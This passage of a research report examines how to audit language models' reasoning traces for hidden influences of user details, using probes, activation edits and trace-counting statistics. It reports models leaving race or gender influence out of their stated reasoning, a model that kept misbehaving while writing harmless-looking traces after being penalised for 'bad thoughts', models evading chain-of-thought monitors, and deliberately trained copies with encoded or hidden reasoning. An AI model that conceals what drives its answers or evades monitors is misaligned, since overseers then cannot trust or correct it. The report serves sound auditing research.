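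| Version of the model | Text-only baseline | Probe before the response | Probe after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a trace first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned to decide at once | 0.621 | 0.997 | No trace |

The reasoning version's 0.664 is barely higher than the baseline of 0.631, and the difference is within the margin of error, so it is not good evidence of even a weak early leaning. The method did detect an early decision in the other version. These results suggest that the reasoning version made its decision during the trace.

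The score of 0.976 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the activations also contain the model's written reasoning. If the last sentence of a trace says that the group has accepted a wrong deadline and someone should correct it, a probe may only be detecting that sentence. Mendi and Bent give this warning about their probes for the model's stated reasons, and it applies to probes for the decision too.

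They also tested whether the content of the trace mattered. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. So part of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still brought decisions modestly but statistically reliably closer to the original ones. This is evidence that the trace contributed to the decision, though it comes from one model and a set of artificial conversations.

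Cox and colleagues don't compare their probes with a text-only baseline, and neither do Esakkiraja and colleagues in their main results. A baseline would be especially useful for the tool decisions. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, so anyone could predict from the text that the model won't call one. The BFCL test combined questions from two collections, one in which a tool fits the request and one in which none does, and differences in style between them might be enough to predict the model's decision.

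Steering doesn't fully solve this problem. If the model's advice depends on the emails, adding a direction that represents "the employee has emails" will change the advice, even though that direction doesn't represent the decision itself. Cox and colleagues accept something similar about their own probes, which seem to detect general concepts such as "impossible". The distinction hardly matters for their tasks, because once the model recognizes that a sentence contains an impossible combination of dates, it has settled whether the sentence contains an anachronism. But a model that recognizes that the employee uses a wheelchair still has to decide what to advise about a stolen report, so the distinction matters a great deal there.

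If a model's answer varies between runs of the same prompt, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game, the model can't have fully decided in advance, so a probe could find at most a leaning toward one answer. Anyone can check for this variation by running the prompt repeatedly, without access to the model's activations.

### What the network represents about the user

These experiments looked for the model's answer, but researchers can use the same methods to find out what a model represents about the person asking. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents the user's expertise. They calculated it by averaging the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences a beginner might write. A prompt's expertise score is how far its activations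 extend in that direction.

The researchers then gave three small open-weight models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding lines such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They scored the activations for expertise and the responses for reading level, using two standard formulas based on sentence length and difficult words. Pushing the activations towards expertise made the responses harder to read, so the direction affects how the models write.

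Race and gender changed the expertise scores but had little effect on reading level, while income changed both. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher expertise scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

If this is right, a model can represent two users differently and still answer them in much the same way. But the evidence has some weaknesses. The caption of the main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race, but it is unclear whether this refers to expertise scores, reading levels or both. Reading level is also a narrow measure, because two responses can have equally long sentences and recommend different things.

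The score may not always reflect an estimate of expertise. The researchers measured it right after the words that describe the user, and the activations for "woman" may happen to extend further in the direction used for the score than those for "man". In a hiring task, Llama-3-8B often had higher expertise scores for candidates it rejected than for those it accepted.

Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates, but steering it towards expertise raised that to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Yet hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender, even though the names on the résumés changed the expertise scores. The most likely explanation is that the names shifted the scores much less than steering did. A direction can have a strong effect when researchers steer hard along it and almost none at the levels that occur naturally. The wheelchair line could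 also change how the model represents the employee without changing its advice.

A personal detail may not act through the same parts of the network for every user. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave models a user's profile and a text that the user had really written. Then they switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to produce that text:

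contribution of a head = average of [ loss without the head − loss with it ]

The loss is lower when the model gives the user's own words a higher probability, so a head with a large positive contribution helps the model write like that user. Only a few heads had large contributions for any one user, and these heads mostly differed between users.

The formula doesn't separate personalization from general skill, because a head that helps write any headline would also score well. To separate them, the researchers would have to repeat the measurement without the profile and subtract the result. The small overlap between users suggests that many of the heads aren't general-purpose, although noisy measurements could also reduce the overlap. Zhang and colleagues studied style and topic, not reasoning traces. If their finding extends to advice, an auditor who has found where one user's details take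 effect may have to repeat the search for the next user.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Steering adds something to a model's activations, so it shows what the model could be made to do. Removing information from the activations is a better test of what the model normally uses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed information about race and gender from models making hiring decisions.

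Researchers asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name or another sign of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in a simple version of the task. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the models began to favor Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points.

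To remove the bias, the researchers found a direction u for race and another for gender, again by comparing averages. They then edited the activations v at every token and in every layer:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u has length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average activations along u. If those averages are 5 and 1, every candidate's activation along u becomes 3. The rest of the activations stay the same.

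The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all four open-weight models, and usually to less than 1. It changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points when the models were not already biased. It also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college. The researchers had found the direction using separate artificial examples that stated race or signaled it through names, so the edit's success with colleges is good evidence that the models inferred race and used it.

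Karvonen and Marks also checked whether traces revealed the bias in commercial models, whose activations they couldn't edit. They searched the prompted reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o and found no mention of race or gender. They then read traces from Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason, for 63 résumés where changing the race or gender had flipped the decision, and found no mention there either. Chance probably explains some of the flips, but it can't explain them all, because interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points.

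The two findings are consistent, but nobody has shown both in the same model. The editing shows that some open-weight models use race and gender internally, while the traces show that some commercial models leave such influences out of their stated reasoning. Editing would plausibly also reduce the bias in Claude 4 Sonnet, but only Anthropic could test that.

Writing a trace sometimes changed the decisions too, even though the traces never mentioned race. With Meta's company description in the prompt, three commercial models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". When they reasoned first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

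### Measuring the trace and the activations together

No study appears to have measured how a personal detail changes both a model's reasoning trace and its activations on the same questions. Fang and colleagues scored only the written steps. Researchers could run this experiment with an open-weight reasoning model and questions that have two main answers, such as filing a complaint or having a quiet conversation.

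The researchers would ask each question alone, with the wheelchair line, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. They would run each version many times and record the activations before the trace, the labels of the written steps, and the share of runs that recommend a quiet conversation. Using only questions without a personal detail, they would train a probe to predict that share and compare the probe with a text-only baseline.

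They could then see which changes occur together. If the wheelchair line leads the model to an early decision, the advice should change most on the questions where the probe's score shifts most. If the line affects only the wording, the steps will change while the score and the advice stay about the same. If the advice changes but the score doesn't, the model probably decides later, or the probe didn't detect the decision.

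To test for a cause, the researchers could undo the shift in the activations. The question comes after the wheelchair line, so the same question tokens appear with and without it. For each of them, the researchers would restore the value along the probe's direction u, again with length 1, to what it was without the line:

x′ = x(with) − [ (x(with) − x(without)) · u ] u

They would do this only while the model processes the prompt, then let it write its trace and answer freely. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier experiments, in which the steering continued to the end.

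Suppose the model recommends a quiet conversation in 40% of runs without the wheelchair line and 60% with it. If the edit brings the rate down to 43%, most of the change depended on an early leaning. If the rate stays at 58%, the line must have acted in another way. For example, the model might draw on the line directly while it writes, which researchers could test by blocking attention to those tokens. An equally large edit in a random direction should leave the rate near 60%.

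The traces from the edited runs would be just as informative. If the model recommends a complaint more often and also goes back to writing about evidence and retaliation, the early leaning had shaped both the reasoning and the advice. If the advice returns to normal but the steps are still about emotional support, those steps probably didn't cause the change in advice.

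## What an audit of written reasoning can establish

Most auditors don't have the access needed to measure a decision inside the network. With a commercial model, they can usually only ask the same question many times, with and without a personal detail, and compare the responses. The table lists four claims an auditor might want to make about the wheelchair line, from weakest to strongest, with the minimum evidence needed to support each.

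| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The text changed | Many traces with and without the line, compared with the model's normal variation and with the effect of an unrelated sentence | Whether the advice changed |
| The answers changed | A count of the advice over many runs of each version | Whether the written reasoning played any part |
| The change in the text contributed to the change in the answers | Traces moved between the two prompts and cut before they reach a conclusion | Which part of the text mattered |
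| The stated reasons are the operative ones | Advice that changes when the facts behind those reasons change, and doesn't change with facts that the trace leaves out | Whether the same holds for other questions |

Changing the fact behind a stated reason shows whether that reason matters, but not whether it is the only one. Suppose the model advises a quiet conversation because the employee can't prove who wrote the report, and switches to advising a complaint once the auditor adds emails that prove it. The auditor should then keep the emails and test the advice with and without the line about the wheelchair. If the advice still shifts and the model never gives the wheelchair as a reason in its traces, its stated reasons are incomplete at best.

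### What the auditor is reading

For the strongest commercial models, an auditor usually reads a summary of the reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the reasoning itself. OpenAI and Google also give developers only summaries, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's guide to its Gemini models. But DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains how to read the model's own chain of thought, and Mistral returns the full reasoning when a developer sets the effort to high.

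Auditors may also want to turn reasoning off, to find out what a model would answer without a trace. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules this out for two of its models, and other providers have similar limits:

| Provider | Reasoning that developers can read | Can they turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary | Not on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Summary | Not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol |
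| Google | Summary | Not on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | Native trace | Yes, on the V4 models |
| Mistral | Native trace | Almost, since the Small and Medium models then reason only minimally |

A summary of a model's reasoning is easily mistaken for the raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists what reasoning six providers exposed in March 2026. It reports that Claude Opus 4 returned raw reasoning to developers, but this conflicts with Anthropic's own account.

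A summary can leave out the sentence an auditor is looking for. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary kept only remarks about how to format the answer. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing mention of a wheelchair may not count as one. The summarizer can also condense two similar traces differently, so an auditor who compares summaries has to measure their normal variation too.

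An auditor who sees only summaries of a model's reasoning can still count answers and change the facts behind a stated reason, but can't move a reasoning trace from one prompt to another. Anthropic and OpenAI return the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which developers can send back but can't read. DeepSeek returns readable text, but in an ordinary conversation its software ignores that text if a developer sends it back. Researchers who want to edit traces therefore usually need to run an open-weight model themselves.

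An auditor could instead ask the model to write its reasoning in the response, as Fang and colleagues did. But this produces only a prompted trace, and Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning.

Native traces are incomplete too, since they contain only what the model wrote down. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking outside readable text than earlier models did. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

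### What silence is worth

An auditor who finds no mention of the user's profile in a trace has weaker evidence that the profile didn't matter if the model often leaves the profile out even when it does matter.

Suppose a profile drives 10% of a model's answers, so that those answers would have been different without it. The model cites the profile in 15% of those cases and never cites it otherwise. Out of 1,000 answers, the profile drives 100, and the traces cite it in 15 of these and leave it out in 85. The traces for the other 900 answers don't mention it either. That makes 985 traces without a citation, and the profile drove the answer in 85 of them:

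P(driven | not cited) = (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

Before reading the trace, the auditor would have put the chance that the profile drove the answer at 10%. An auditor who finds no mention of the profile should lower that estimate only to 8.6%. If the model cited the profile in 90% of the cases where it mattered, the estimate would instead fall to 1.1%.

Reading more traces helps, but slowly. In this example only 1.5% of all traces cite the profile, so an auditor who reads 50 of them has a 47% chance of finding no citation, even though the profile probably drove about five of those answers. The auditor would have to read about 200 traces to have a 95% chance of finding at least one citation.

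The assumption that the model cites the profile only when the profile drove the answer is generous. If the model also cited it in 5% of the 900 answers that the profile didn't drive, those 45 citations would outnumber the 15 accurate ones, and only 25% of the traces that cite the profile would belong to answers that the profile drove.

If the auditor knows the citation rate and needless citations are rare, the traces can give an estimate for the whole set of answers:

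share driven = share of traces that cite the profile / citation rate

If 1.5% of traces cite the profile, and traces cite it in 15% of the cases where it drives the answer, then the profile drove an estimated 10% of answers. But the citation rate has to come from the same kind of task. Duzan and Stickland's monitor detected 16% of switches on everyday choices and 93% on coding tasks. Using those rates would suggest that the profile drove about 9% or 1.6% of answers, respectively. Reading traces alone can't establish the right rate, because it depends on how many answers change when the profile does.

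### Training a model to write steadier traces

A developer who finds drift might try to train it away. Fang and colleagues tried two methods on three small open-weight models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. A judge model had to give each preferred response top marks for helpfulness and find that it acknowledged the personal detail as irrelevant and wasn't distracted by it.

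In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes four responses to a question, each response gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write the ones that beat the group's average. The basic reward was

reward = format score − DTW(labels of the steps, labels of a reference trace)

The reference trace came from a good answer to the same question. DTW is the drift score from the main experiments. For format, a response earned 0.25 points for marking its steps, 0.25 for marking its answer, and 0.5 if every step was at least two characters long, for a maximum of 1.

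Both methods reduced drift on all three models. These are the largest reductions:

| Model | DTW before training | DTW after training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.204 | DPO |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.215 | GRPO |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.309 | 0.186 | GRPO |

Under GRPO, much of the improvement depended on the format score. DTW fell by 0.003 to 0.007 when the researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B only for low drift, and by 0.013 to 0.018 when they added the format score. A model can earn the full format score without handling the personal detail any better. Perhaps a more regular layout makes all traces look alike to the labeler, but the researchers didn't test the format score alone. They also report raw drift for the trained models without a new noise floor, so part of the reduction may come from traces varying less even without a personal detail.

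Human readers didn't always see an improvement. Three annotators looked for steps whose reasoning depended on the personal detail, and a response passed if at least two found none. On Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the share that passed rose by 2 to 13 percentage points. On Phi-4-mini, it rose by 7 points with DPO but fell by 15.4 points with GRPO, even though both versions of GRPO had lowered the drift score.

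Fang and colleagues suggest that GRPO led Phi-4-mini to optimize for perceived helpfulness, which did rise. But the reward has no term for helpfulness and reflects it only through the judge's choice of a helpful reference. A simpler explanation is that a step can receive the correct label and still use the detail.

The question about the neighbor's adopted children shows how this can happen. Before training, the model's answer changed from yes to no when the line about being conventionally attractive was included. After training, the answer is yes again and all three labels match those of the original trace, so the drift score is zero. But the model discusses the user's attractiveness in two of the three steps, and in one it speculates that being attractive may have made the user feel a need to assess the neighbor's family.

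The larger problem is that GRPO's reward depends on the written steps and not on what the answer recommends. A model trained this way on the workplace question could learn to write about evidence and retaliation again and still advise a quiet conversation, because the line about the wheelchair is still in its prompt and could still influence the advice. DPO compares whole responses, so it might change the advice as well. But it also teaches the model to write that the personal detail is irrelevant, which makes that statement weak evidence that the model ignored the detail.

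Training can change a model's written reasoning without changing its behavior. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers penalized a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but wrote harmless-looking traces. Training on the final answer can have a similar effect. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes "feedback spillover", in which penalizing a model for mentioning something in its output also makes it mention it less in its reasoning, even if its behavior stays the same. A company that trained its assistant not to bring up disability in replies might therefore accidentally remove mentions of it from the traces.

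To find out whether the decision became steadier, a developer has to count answers before and after training. Suppose the untrained model recommends a quiet conversation in 40% of runs without the wheelchair line and 60% with it. There are several possible results after training:

| Without the line | With the line | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | Training changed the text but not the decision |
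| 41% | 42% | The decision is steadier |
| 60% | 61% | The decision is steadier, but everyone now gets the advice that wheelchair users used to get |

The developer should use questions and personal details that weren't part of the training, and check that the emails matter equally with and without the line.

### Calibrating an audit on models with known behavior

Auditors can learn how far to trust a method by trying it on a model whose behavior they already know. Liu and colleagues built such models from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model. They used three kinds of puzzle, including counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. Another small model solved fewer than 20% of these puzzles without a reasoning trace and more than 90% with one.

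The researchers trained separate copies of OLMo on 5,000 examples of each puzzle:

- The healthy copy learned from questions with sound reasoning and correct answers.
- The post-hoc copy learned from the same reasoning and answers, but its prompts already gave the correct answer.
- The internalized copy learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle and then give the correct answer.
- The encoded copy learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and important words.

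Since the healthy and post-hoc copies learned from the same written reasoning, an auditor who only read their traces would have little chance of telling them apart. The researchers instead measured how much the answer depended on the trace, using a score they call necessity:

necessity = [ ln p(with) − ln p(without) ] / −[ ln p(with) + ln p(without) ]

p(with) is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, and p(without) is the probability of the same answer when the model is prompted not to reason. Necessity is 0.91 if the probability drops from 90% to 10% without the trace, and 0 if it stays the same.

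As training went on, necessity distinguished the post-hoc copy from the healthy one on all three puzzles. A similar score, based on replacing the trace with irrelevant reasoning, identified the internalized copy, and another, based on rewording the trace, identified the encoded copy. The rewording signal was clearest early in training and then tended to fade, so an audit that tests a model only once might miss it.

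This is a useful demonstration, but the post-hoc copy was an easy case because the prompt still stated the correct answer when the researchers measured its necessity, so the model could copy it. The wheelchair line would at most incline a model toward an answer. Low necessity is also harder to interpret when a model can answer well without reasoning, as it probably can with workplace advice. The trace may change the advice even if the model doesn't need it to answer well.

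The formula can also give a higher score when the trace matters less. It gives a necessity of 0.67 when the probability drops from 99% to 95%, but only 0.54 when it drops from 50% to 10%, although the trace clearly matters more in the second case. Auditors who use the score should report the two probabilities with it.

Outsiders can't compute necessity for some leading models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can't run without reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't provide the model's token probabilities while it reasons.

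For an audit of personalization, the test models should match the real problem more closely. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model to recommend a quiet conversation instead of a complaint when the wheelchair line is present, without mentioning the line in its trace. A second copy would make the same switch and say why, and a third would write more sympathetically without changing its advice. Auditors who don't know which copy is which would then apply their method to all three. How often they missed an influence or raised a false alarm would give the rates needed for the calculation about silence. Trained influences may be cruder than those that arise by themselves, so the test would probably overstate the method's accuracy.

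### Why auditors should still read traces

Comparing traces is cheap, and it works on open-ended questions that have no correct answer.

Reading traces also helps an auditor decide what to test. Suppose there are 100 personal details that might affect the advice on one question. Testing each in 200 runs, plus 200 runs with no detail, takes 20,200 runs. If the auditor uses the traces to narrow the list to ten, testing takes 2,200 runs. The auditor should also test a few randomly chosen details that no trace mentions, to estimate how many details affect the advice without appearing in the traces.

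A trace can also suggest which fact to change. An auditor who sees only that the model advises a quiet conversation doesn't know where to start. If the employee's lack of proof appears in the trace, the obvious next step is to add the emails.

Some traces also state an influence openly, as when Grok 4.1 Fast counted an applicant's likely minority background in her favor. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found monitoring a model's reasoning far more effective than monitoring its actions alone. That work looked for misbehavior such as cheating on a task, which may take more written planning than reacting to one line about a user. But a stated influence still gives the auditor a specific claim to test and the developer an early warning.

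Written reasoning can be a problem in itself, whatever caused the answer. If an assistant shows an employee reasoning that assumes someone in a wheelchair couldn't cope with a formal complaint, the company needs to fix that even if the advice would have been the same without the assumption.
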